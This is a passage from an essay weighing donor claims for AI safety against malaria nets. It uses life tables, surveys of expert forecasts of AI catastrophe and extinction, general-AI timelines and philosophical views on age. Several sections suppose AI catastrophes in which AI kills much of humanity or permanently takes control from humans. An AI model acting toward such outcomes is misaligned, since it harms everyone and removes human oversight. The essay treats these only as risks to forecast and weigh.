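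### Niger and Japan

Countries with young populations also tend to be poor, and people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people of the same age in rich countries. A young population raises the average years of life at stake, while shorter life expectancy lowers it. Visic gives a median age of 15.7 for Niger and 50.2 for Japan. Nearly 46% of people in Niger are under 15 and under 3% are 65 or over, compared with 11% and 30% in Japan.

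A person in Japan has more years of life at stake than someone of the same age in Niger or Mali. According to GeoRank's country comparisons, a 30-year-old can expect another 55.6 years in Japan, 41.8 in Niger and 40.2 in Mali. A person lives at most ten years in a decade, so the 30-year-old in Japan has at least 45.6 years at stake in a catastrophe ten years away. GeoRank puts the odds of living from 30 to 40 in Niger at about 97%, which leaves the 30-year-old there with about 32. For a catastrophe twenty years away, the figures are at least 35.6 in Japan and about 22.5 in Niger. The 30-year-old in Japan therefore has a third more years at stake than the one in Niger if the catastrophe happens today, and well over 50% more if it happens in twenty years.

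If we compare typical people instead, those in Niger have more years at stake. The median person in Japan is 50 and has about 35 years left, or slightly more. The median person in Niger is nearly 16. Total life expectancy there is 61.9 years at birth and 71.8 for people who reach 30, so a 16-year-old has between 46 and 56 years left. In 25 years, the Japanese person would be 75 and the person in Niger only 41. The younger age in Niger more than makes up for the shorter life expectancy, and a later arrival date increases the advantage.

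The strongest claim to AI safety work, however, belongs to a very young child in a country where people live long. A Japanese one-year-old has at least 84 years left, while a one-year-old in Niger has at most 71. Uncomfortably, this means that being born in a poor country weakens a child's claim. The same reduction would apply to the claims of children at risk of malaria, most of whom live in such countries. Using the world life table for everyone would avoid this by giving children of the same age equal claims, and the strongest claims on both sides would then rest on nearly the same number of years. But the figures would no longer reflect how long either child can actually expect to live.

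Early deaths explain a large part of the difference between the two countries. In Niger, total life expectancy is almost ten years higher for people who reach 30 than for newborns, while in Japan it is only half a year higher. A child in Niger who survives the dangerous early years has a much longer life ahead than life expectancy at birth suggests, so using the figure at birth can understate what a child gains if a net saves her.

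Adults in poor countries also have weaker claims because higher death rates make them less likely to live to the arrival date. At Malawi's 2018 death rates, listed in the UN Statistics Division's *Probability of dying in the five year interval following specified age*, a 20-year-old man has a 13% chance of dying within 25 years, compared with under 6% for men worldwide. Figures for 2024 from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare imply that 84% of Japanese men and 93% of Japanese women aged 65 live to 75, compared with 73% and 76% in Malawi.

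### What the life table leaves out

Demographers call a table with fixed death rates, like this one, a period life table. The 5-year-old's 71.4 years assume that when she is 80, in 2101, she will face the same risk of death as an 80-year-old does in 2026. This is unlikely, because medicine has steadily improved. World life expectancy at birth rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026. Visic notes in *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* that such a figure is not a forecast for any individual. An American born in 1990 had a life expectancy of 75.4 years at that year's death rates, and one born in 2026 has 79.8.

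Life expectancy may rise more slowly in future. Live Forever Club's *Global life expectancy on the rise* (2024), which summarises the UN's projections, reports a gain of 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024 and a further rise from 73.3 to 77.4 years by 2054. The annual gain would fall from about three and a half months to about seven weeks. Even so, the period table understates the years at stake for almost everyone. If a 60-year-old in 2051 could expect two more years of life than a 60-year-old today, the 35-year-old's years at stake in a catastrophe 25 years away would rise from 19.4 to 21.2, or by 9%. Two extra years at age 85 would raise her figure for a catastrophe fifty years away from 2.3 to 3.0, or by about a third. The table's figures for distant dates are therefore the least reliable in proportion to their size, although they stay small.

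The error does not give AI safety much of an advantage over malaria aid, because a child saved by a net would also live through decades of improving medicine. If anything, those improvements strengthen her claim more than an adult's with the same risk reduction, since more of her life lies in the future.

Death rates can also rise. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by almost four years between 1958 and 1960, when a famine struck China. A life table from 2021 would apply pandemic death rates to the rest of everyone's life. The 2026 table avoids this, but it is a projection that the UN made in 2024, and Visic expects the next revision in July 2027.

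Data on old people in poor countries are also weak. On the Malawian figures, a man of 65 has a 22% chance of living to 90, compared with 18% for men worldwide, even though Malawian men have much worse survival chances than average at younger ages. Poor records or assumptions about old age in the estimates are a more likely explanation than unusually hardy old men. The UN Population Division (2024) applied a broader range of adjustments to its old-age estimates in its latest edition. An error of this kind would change the claims of older people in poor countries but hardly affect those of children, who have few years at stake beyond 90.

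The years at stake also differ widely among people of the same age. If AI arrives in ten years, a 65-year-old woman has 10.1 years at stake and a 65-year-old man has 7.6, on the world table. Someone of 65 with advanced heart disease has far fewer than either. For a real choice between two known people, a table that fits their sex, country and health would be better. None of these tables allows for the possibility that advanced AI will lengthen lives, which could add far more years than ordinary medical progress and would matter most to people who are already old.

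## How a forecast of AI catastrophe becomes one person's risk of death

The strength of a person's claim depends on how many years of life she would lose in an AI catastrophe and how likely she is to lose them. Forecasters hardly ever publish that probability. They give the probability of human extinction, of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, or of people permanently losing control over their own future, which might kill nobody. Only some of these forecasts have a deadline, such as 2030 or 2100.

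A forecast of AI catastrophe is easy to mistake for a forecast of death. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building AI far smarter than humans, put the median view among AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the researchers had answered a wider question, which also covered humans surviving without any power over their future. Some of their 10% is for that outcome, and nobody knows how much.

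### From a catastrophe to one death

Turning a forecast into a personal AI death risk takes three numbers. Let p(t) be the probability that the catastrophe strikes t years from now, and k the share of people it kills. The third number, S(a + t)/S(a), is the chance that a person now aged *a* is still alive at that point, which comes from the life table. Her risk is

k × [p(1) × S(a + 1)/S(a) + p(2) × S(a + 2)/S(a) + …]

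with one term for each year up to the forecast's deadline.

Suppose the forecast is a 5% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, so that k is 1. Spread evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026, that is 0.068% a year. A person faces this risk only while she is alive, so her total risk is 0.068% times the number of those years she can expect to live. A 20-year-old on the world life table can expect 57.3 more years, nearly all of them before 2100, so her risk is 3.9%. A 65-year-old can expect 17.9 more years, so her risk is 1.2%.

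If the same 5% is instead concentrated in the next ten years, at 0.5% a year, the 20-year-old will almost certainly live through the decade, so her risk is 5.0%. The 65-year-old can expect to live nine of the ten years, so her risk is 4.5%. Bringing the danger forward raises the younger person's risk by less than a third but nearly quadruples the older person's. A forecast of 5% by 2100 is therefore a fair guide to a 20-year-old's risk, but it is of little use for a 65-year-old unless we also know how the probability is spread over the years.

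The share of people killed can matter even more than the timing. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300, so a 10% chance of a million deaths gives the average person a risk of about 1 in 83,000. A 10% chance of extinction gives each person a 1 in 10 risk, while a purely financial disaster adds no risk of death.

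In a catastrophe short of extinction, k also differs from person to person. A pathogen might kill mainly old people, and a nuclear war might kill mainly people in the countries fighting it.

### What forecasters have predicted

The most useful current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*,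 a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption.

The table sets these beside answers to the same kind of question from 2022. All the figures are medians.

| Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
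| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The 2022 rows show earlier forecasts from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters have since raised their estimate for 2030 tenfold but have hardly changed the one for 2100. The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half what it was, but the two groups of experts are different people, so the drop may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

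The experts' current figure for 2100 happens to be 5%, the same as in the worked example. Their other two figures put 0.3 percentage points of that before the end of 2030, 1.7 points in the next twenty years and 3 points in the fifty after that. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 20-year-old's risk of dying in it would be about 4.0% and the 65-year-old's about 1.5%. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, their risks would be 0.4% and 0.15%.

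The 2022 tournament helps to narrow that range. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament's experts put extinction from AI this century, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left, near 3%. That is a quarter of their 12% for an AI catastrophe. If a quarter of catastrophes kill practically everyone and the rest kill at least a tenth of humanity, the average share killed is at least 32%. Using the 2026 forecast, the 20-year-old's risk is then at least 1.3% and the 65-year-old's at least about 0.5%. These figures are rough because they mix medians from separate questions and separate groups. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction made up a smaller part of the danger from catastrophes of every kind than the experts did. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the superforecasters' medians as 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 1%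 for extinction, against 20% and 6% among the experts.

### Ten per cent with no date

The most often quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports these details. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, so they were already 21 months old.

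It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Neither the median nor the mean gives one person's risk of death, because the question has no deadline and does not separate death from loss of power. If the whole 10% were the chance of extinction within ten years, a 20-year-old's risk of dying from AI would be 10%. If it were the chance of extinction after 2100, her risk would be close to zero. If it were the chance that humanity survives under the rule of machines, her risk might be exactly zero.

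*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each participant in the 2023 round answered one of three versions of the question. The version without a deadline had a mean of 16.2%, and the version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%, with a median of 5% in both. Different people answered each version, but the closeness of the results suggests that most researchers who fear such an outcome expect it within a century, though a 65-year-old could easily die of something else first. The third version asked about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10%, twice that of the other two. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher, and the researchers' answers must have depended partly on how AI Impacts worded the question.

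Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the question because they think it encourages people to see AI as a threat to human existence. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of the method have made the survey seem less credible than it is.

Newer surveys are no easier to convert into a personal risk of death. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026 and found that 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, which could mean a probability of 2% or 40%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed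 more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflects what most of them think.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Because it has a date, this is one of the few public estimates that convert directly into one person's risk of death. It implies a risk of more than 10% for a 20-year-old and more than 9% for a 65-year-old. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) makes the same point about estimates in *The problem with P(doom)*.

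In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also launched a public dashboard of disaster forecasts by several leading AI models. It reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. According to Harford, the models put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These upper limits are too loose to show whether the models' estimates are higher than the human panel's.

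### When general AI arrives and when disaster strikes

Forecasters have written far more about when AI will match humans than about when it might kill them. A forecast date for general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is at best the earliest date such a system could take over. A takeover might come decades later or never.

Even the dates for general AI vary widely. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. In the same round, AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098. The survey's team could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two questions that sound almost identical.

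*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of general AI that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The institute counts an AI as general only if it outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, uses its own definition, and in July 2026 its roughly 1,900 forecasters on this question expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of the researchers think general AI already exists.

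The shortest forecasts became shorter in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence behind METR's conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the AI Futures Project's new dates too early and puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

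None of these is a date for a catastrophe. But Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He gave no percentage, and an overthrow might kill few people. Mother Jones calls the idea of a government falling by May an outlier and reports that most people who worry about these risks expect them in a few years.

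The 2026 panel puts the danger much later. Three of the experts' five percentage points fall after 2050. If the probability rises steadily between the panel's dates, half of the five points will have accumulated by about 2058, which is the experts' median date if a catastrophe happens this century. The same method gives a median of about 2060 for the superforecasters.

The time between the arrival of general AI and a catastrophe greatly affects an older person's risk of dying in it. Suppose someone expects general AI in 2027 and sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If the catastrophe came at once, a 65-year-old man's risk would be nearly 5%. If it came 25 years later, his risk would be about 0.9%, because only 18% of men his age live to 90 on the world life table. Treating the date of general AI as the date of the catastrophe would therefore overstate his risk about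 fivefold. A 20-year-old's risk would hardly change, because most people that age will still be alive in 25 years.

### When AI would match every other cause of death

A risk of 1% or 4% is easier to judge when compared with the person's chance of dying of anything else over the same period. If the two are equal, AI is as dangerous to that person as all diseases, accidents and violence together.

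Bostrom puts the annual death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at about 0.05% to 0.08%, or 0.5% to 0.8% over ten years. A probability of less than 1% that a catastrophe kills everyone in the next decade would therefore be enough to match such a person's risk of death from all other causes.

Older people are much more likely to die from ordinary causes. On the world life table, a 50-year-old has about a 7% chance of dying before 60. An 80-year-old has a 5.9% chance of dying within a year, and that risk rises with age. About 60% of people aged 80 die before 90.

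| Person | Probability of dying from other causes in ten years | Hubinger's 10% compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 20 to 25, rich country | 0.5% to 0.8% | 12 to 20 times as high |
| Aged 50, world average | About 7% | About 1.4 times as high |
| Aged 80, world average | About 60% | About a sixth |

If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI is by far the greatest danger to a young person's life, and more dangerous to a 50-year-old than everything else combined. An 80-year-old could still reasonably worry more about heart disease.

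The panel's forecasts give a less dramatic result. If the experts' probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.8% by the end of 2036. A young person's risk of dying from AI would then match her ordinary risk of death if every such catastrophe killed everyone. If a third of humanity died on average, her risk from AI would be about 0.27%, or a third to a half of her ordinary risk. The superforecasters' probability reaches about 0.33% by 2036, less than half the experts' figure. In the rapid scenario, the experts' probability reaches 2.2%, and AI would match or exceed a young person's other risks even if a third of people died. For a 50-year-old, the experts' median is far below 7% in every scenario.

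How the risk from AI compares with other causes of death depends on where people live as well as how old they are. A 20-year-old man in Malawi is more than twice as likely to die within 25 years as men of his age worldwide, so a catastrophe would have to be more than twice as likely to match his risk of dying from other causes. But that doesn't weaken his claim to protection from AI to the same extent, because a person who already faces many dangers loses nearly as much from an added 1% risk of death as someone who faces few. Matching other causes of death is a useful sign that a danger is serious. The comparison also shows why people of different ages may reasonably react differently to the same forecast, but it doesn't determine whose claim to protection is stronger.

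Regulators often set limits on the risk to society as a whole. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, the probability the MIT panel gave, as "intolerable". But one person's risk of dying in a disaster that kills a million people is very small, and only that individual risk matters in a non-aggregative theory.

### Whose probability should count

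*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of disaster from AI, which range from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The two also define disaster differently. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, to see how much they would still disagree after discussing the same questions at length. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

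The gap between the two groups narrows from more than 160-fold to about 30-fold when the question is closer to what a personal risk requires. The institute also asked both groups for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Since at least 60% of people would die in such an event, an average person's risk by 2100 is at least 19% on the concerned group's estimate and 0.6% on the sceptics', ignoring the chance of dying of something else first.

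Past accuracy does not settle who is right. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done equally well overall on 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Three years of ordinary questions may reveal little about how well people judge an unprecedented event decades away, and we cannot wait for the outcome to score a forecast of human extinction. Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, since we can observe those and might learn something from them about large ones.

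The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster of that smaller kind, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the general public 35%. If such events come sooner or more often than the panel expects, that would be a reason to trust the more worried forecasters.

Each group of forecasters also has its own bias. Someone who fears AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Other biases would lower the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers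 know little about basic AI safety ideas, so some low estimates may come from people who have never considered the arguments. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

A donor who can't tell which side is right has to combine the two numbers, and the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100 and a catastrophe kills everyone, a 20-year-old's risk of dying in it is 7.8% using the ordinary average and 1.2% using the geometric mean. The ordinary average is right if only one group understands the situation and each is equally likely to be that group. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy guesses at the same quantity and are as likely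 to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The concerned and the sceptics seem to have different views of how AI will develop, which favours the ordinary average. But that average depends almost entirely on the higher number. It would still be about 10% if the sceptics' estimate were 0.0012%, so a donor who uses it has to be sure that the concerned group's estimate deserves equal weight.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both averages. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they reposted in autumn 2026, they argue that these probabilities do not come from any validated method and may be only guesses. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that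 reasonable people can reject.

That last point is close to Scanlon's test, and a contractualist has to take it seriously. A donor who funds AI safety must be able to justify the choice to a child who then catches malaria. "Some experts say 20%" is a weak justification if the experts can't explain the number, whereas the child's own risk is estimated by counting deaths. But the donor isn't restricting anyone's freedom, and leaving AI out of the comparison because there is no reliable number has the same effect as setting the probability of catastrophe at zero, which is also a guess and one that few forecasters share. Weak evidence is a reason to use a cautious figure and state the range around it.

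The strength of a person's claim also shouldn't depend on her own beliefs about the danger. Otherwise, a frightened person would have a stronger claim than a calm one in the same danger, and a baby, who believes nothing about malaria or AI, would have no claim. The donor needs one estimate for everyone, based on the best available evidence, and the people who lose out should be as able to challenge it as those who gain.

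## Whether the young have a stronger claim than the old

Two people who face the same danger can have claims of different strength, because one would lose more by dying than the other. The calculations so far have measured that difference in years of life. Philosophers and health economists have proposed several other measures, mostly in debates about who should get a scarce organ or a place on a dialysis machine. The choice of measure could matter a great deal to a donor, because malaria mainly kills very young children, while an AI catastrophe would threaten people of every age.

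Each measure can be tested on three people. A 2-year-old may soon die of malaria, and a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old may die in an AI catastrophe ten years from now. Suppose a bed net lowers the child's chance of death by exactly as much as safety research lowers the chance of the catastrophe, so that the three claims differ only in age and timing. On the world life table, the expected loss is about 74 years of life for the child, 47.3 for the 20-year-old and just under 6 for the 70-year-old, who has roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching 80. Measured by years lost, the 20-year-old's claim is 64% as strong as the child's and the 70-year-old's is 8% as strong.

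### Equal claims for every life

The British bioethicist John Harris, in *The Value of Life* (1985), makes a case for ignoring age altogether. Everyone who wants to go on living values the same thing, the rest of their life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and a person with little time left may value it as much as someone with decades, so both suffer the same injustice if their lives are cut short. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, where the rescuers cannot save everyone, and thinks it would be unfair to choose by date of birth.

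If every life counts equally, age matters only because it affects the chance of dying of something else before the catastrophe. The 20-year-old's claim is then 99% as strong as the child's, and the 70-year-old's is about two-thirds as strong. The 20-year-old's claim is about one and a half times as strong as it would be if we counted years of life instead, and the 70-year-old's is nearly nine times as strong.

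Harris admits that some cases are difficult for this argument. Suppose two patients need the only dialysis machine, which would give one of them six months and the other ten years. Many people would choose the patient who would gain ten years, even if both want to live just as much. Harris objects to counting years instead because it can favour giving 121,000 people one extra month each over giving 1,000 people ten extra years each, since the months add up to slightly more. But that result depends on adding up years across people. A non-aggregative theory that compares people in pairs would favour someone who gains ten years over someone who gains a month. Such a theory can count years without the consequence that Harris finds bizarre, while the dialysis case remains a problem for the view that the two patients have equal claims.

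The child and the 70-year-old are rather like the dialysis patients, because the child would lose 74 years of life and the 70-year-old, dying at 80, would lose about 8.5. The gap between the child and the 20-year-old is much smaller. One could reasonably ignore age when comparing those two and still think it decisive against the 70-year-old.

Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, raises another problem with counting lives saved. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people ventilated paralysed children by hand, and each new shift arguably saved the same child again. Similarly, a bed net protects a child for a few years, after which she may need protection again. Safety research might also only postpone a catastrophe. If the length of the life saved is irrelevant, everyone has as strong a claim to a one-year postponement as to permanent prevention, which is hard to believe.

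The argument also rests on a person's wish to go on living, and a 2-year-old has no conception of the rest of her life. On a strict reading, she might have no claim to a bed net, and AI safety would take priority by default. I doubt many people would accept that conclusion, since she would lose her life whether or not she could wish to keep it.

### A fair innings

Harris also considers a compromise based on a "fair innings", a reasonable span of life that might be set at seventy years. Anyone who dies younger has missed out on a fair share, and any years after seventy are a bonus. People under seventy have equal claims, but those over seventy must give way to them when a choice is unavoidable. Harris calls this rule a "counsel of despair".

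On the arrival date, the 20-year-old would be 30, well short of 70, so her claim remains almost equal to the child's. The 70-year-old would be 80, so the child's claim completely outweighs hers, as it does the claim of anyone now over 60.

Harris recognises that the threshold is hard to defend. If fairness puts a 30-year-old ahead of a 75-year-old, the 30-year-old can say that a 40-year-old has already had a fairer innings than she has. The same reasoning would put a 20-year-old ahead of her, and so on down to the newborn. Harris considers the reply that if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner who gets four minutes has not had a fairer chance than one who gets three. He thinks this reply has some force but is incomplete, because in life, unlike the mile, the distance covered also has value.

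Tsuchiya (2000) reports in *QALYs and ageism* that the philosopher Michael Lockwood accepts that the younger person should have priority even without a threshold. This view favours the child over the 20-year-old. If the donor saves the child, the two die at about 76 and 30, which is less unequal than deaths at 2 and 78. Holm reports that Harris, by contrast, later rejected the fair innings argument and held that age should never count.

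In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) measures a fair innings in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) over a whole lifetime, counting a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. He concludes that fairness requires more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone would. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, reproduces his estimates, which put the fair innings for British men at 61 QALYs. Expected lifetime QALYs for people in the professional classes were 65.8 at birth, 66.0 at age 20, 67.6 at 60 and 73.9 at 80.

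The simplest weight divides the fair innings by the lifetime total a person can expect. That gives 0.93 for the 2-year-old, 0.92 for the 20-year-old and about 0.87 for the 70-year-old. Multiplying the years lost by these weights barely changes the relative strength of the three claims. Someone who cares more about inequality can raise the weights to a higher power, but even at the tenth power the 20-year-old's weight is 97% of the child's, while the 70-year-old's is about half of the child's.

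The weights do more for children in poor countries. Their shorter life expectancy weakens their claims when we count years alone, but it also gives them larger weights. Under the simplest formula, the two effects cancel exactly for newborns, so each newborn's weighted claim equals the fair innings, wherever she is born.

All of this assumes ex ante claims, and the weights differ if claims are ex post. Tsuchiya explains that a young person who will die soon without treatment gets a weight above 1, because she will fall far short of a fair innings. A child who would die at 2 has a weight of about 30, and a 20-year-old who would die at 30 has a weight of about 2. Applying those weights to every year gained would exaggerate the difference, since the child becomes better off with each year she lives. If we recalculate the weight each year, the child's claim is nearly four times as strong as the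 20-year-old's, compared with about one and a half times if we count years without weighting them. Fair-innings weights therefore strengthen the claim to malaria aid if claims are ex post, but make hardly any difference if they are ex ante.

### Complete lives and the infant's weaker claim

Many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a baby. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) builds this judgment into its "complete lives system". The system gives priority to people who have not yet lived a complete life, and adjusts for how long each patient would live if treated and how many lives the doctors could save. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40 and lower for infants and the old. The 20-year-old would still be in the favoured range in ten years, so her claim is stronger than the child's. The paper's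 curve of priority against age has no numerical scale, but if her claim is stronger at all, it must be more than one and a half times as strong as the years lost suggest.

"Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions" gives two reasons for placing adolescents above infants. Adolescents have received years of education and parental care that would go to waste, and they have developed personalities and long-term plans that only a full life can fulfil. The individualist restriction rules out the first reason, because the wasted effort is mainly a loss to other people. The age weights once used to measure the global burden of disease have a similar problem, since they peak at 25 because adults support the young and the old. The second reason does describe a loss to the person who dies.

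Persad and colleagues deny that their system is ageist, since everyone who is now 65 was once 25. This defence works less well for protection from AI. It assumes that a person who gives way in old age had priority when she was young, but nobody was offering protection from AI when today's 70-year-old was 20. Their distributive defence still holds, because the 70-year-old has had fifty more years of life than today's 20-year-old, whatever the policy was.

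Critics argue that the system treats children unfairly. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel reply to Kerstein and Bognar, who also put adolescents ahead of infants but on a different basis. However, the system's designers wrote it to allocate hearts and vaccines, which can't be converted into other resources, not to divide a donor's budget. They said it would be premature to apply it to health care as a whole.

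The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the infant's weaker claim in a way that fits contractualism better. On his account, how much a death matters to someone depends partly on how closely memory, plans, beliefs and character connect her, at the time, to the person she would have become. A 2-year-old will remember almost nothing of being 2 and has no plans for being 40. Her present stake in her later life, which McMahan calls a time-relative interest, is therefore weak relative to the number of years she would lose.

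There is no agreed figure for this discount, but we can work out how large it must be to change the ranking. The 20-year-old's 47.3 years are 64% of the child's 74, so her claim is stronger than the child's if the child's connection to her own future is less than 64% as strong as an adult's. At half strength, the 20-year-old's claim is 1.3 times the child's. The 70-year-old's claim is stronger than the child's only if the connection is less than 8% as strong as an adult's.

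### Bostrom's four stances

These theories disagree partly about who is worse off, a question that matters to anyone who gives extra weight to the claims of the worst off. Bostrom considers it while working out when to launch superintelligence, and lists four ways in which age might affect the answer:

- **Remaining years.** People with fewer years left are worse off, because death is close.
- **Years already had.** People who have lived fewer years are worse off.
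- **Total years.** People with shorter whole lives are worse off.
- **A full cup.** Dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer makes nobody significantly better off.

Bostrom rejects the idea that the years a person has already lived should affect their claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim because he has lived less. He thinks their claims are equal, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has fewer years left.

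The case is persuasive because it holds everything else fixed, with either patient gaining the same twenty years at the same age. But it doesn't show that early death has no special weight. The malaria victim dies at 2 and the AI victim at 30, so their lifespans differ as well as their current ages. Someone who agrees with Bostrom about the dose can still give the child priority because her life would be so much shorter.

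His suggestion that the 20-year-old might come first is less convincing. It resembles the rule of treating the sickest patient first, which Persad and colleagues reject for goods that are persistently scarce. How close someone is to death now is a poor measure of how her whole life will compare with other people's.

The total-years stance would give older people extra weight if Bostrom's expectation for rich countries is right. He expects people of around 80 to have the shortest total lives and the young to have the longest, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. With the fixed death rates of the world life table, the order is reversed. The 2-year-old can expect to reach 76, the 20-year-old 77 and the 70-year-old about 84. Either way the totals are close, so this stance hardly changes the three claims.

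If a life is complete at seventy, only the years before that age count. The child then has about 63 years to lose, the 20-year-old has 36.5, and the 70-year-old has none. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and lost independence. If AI restored youthful health, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

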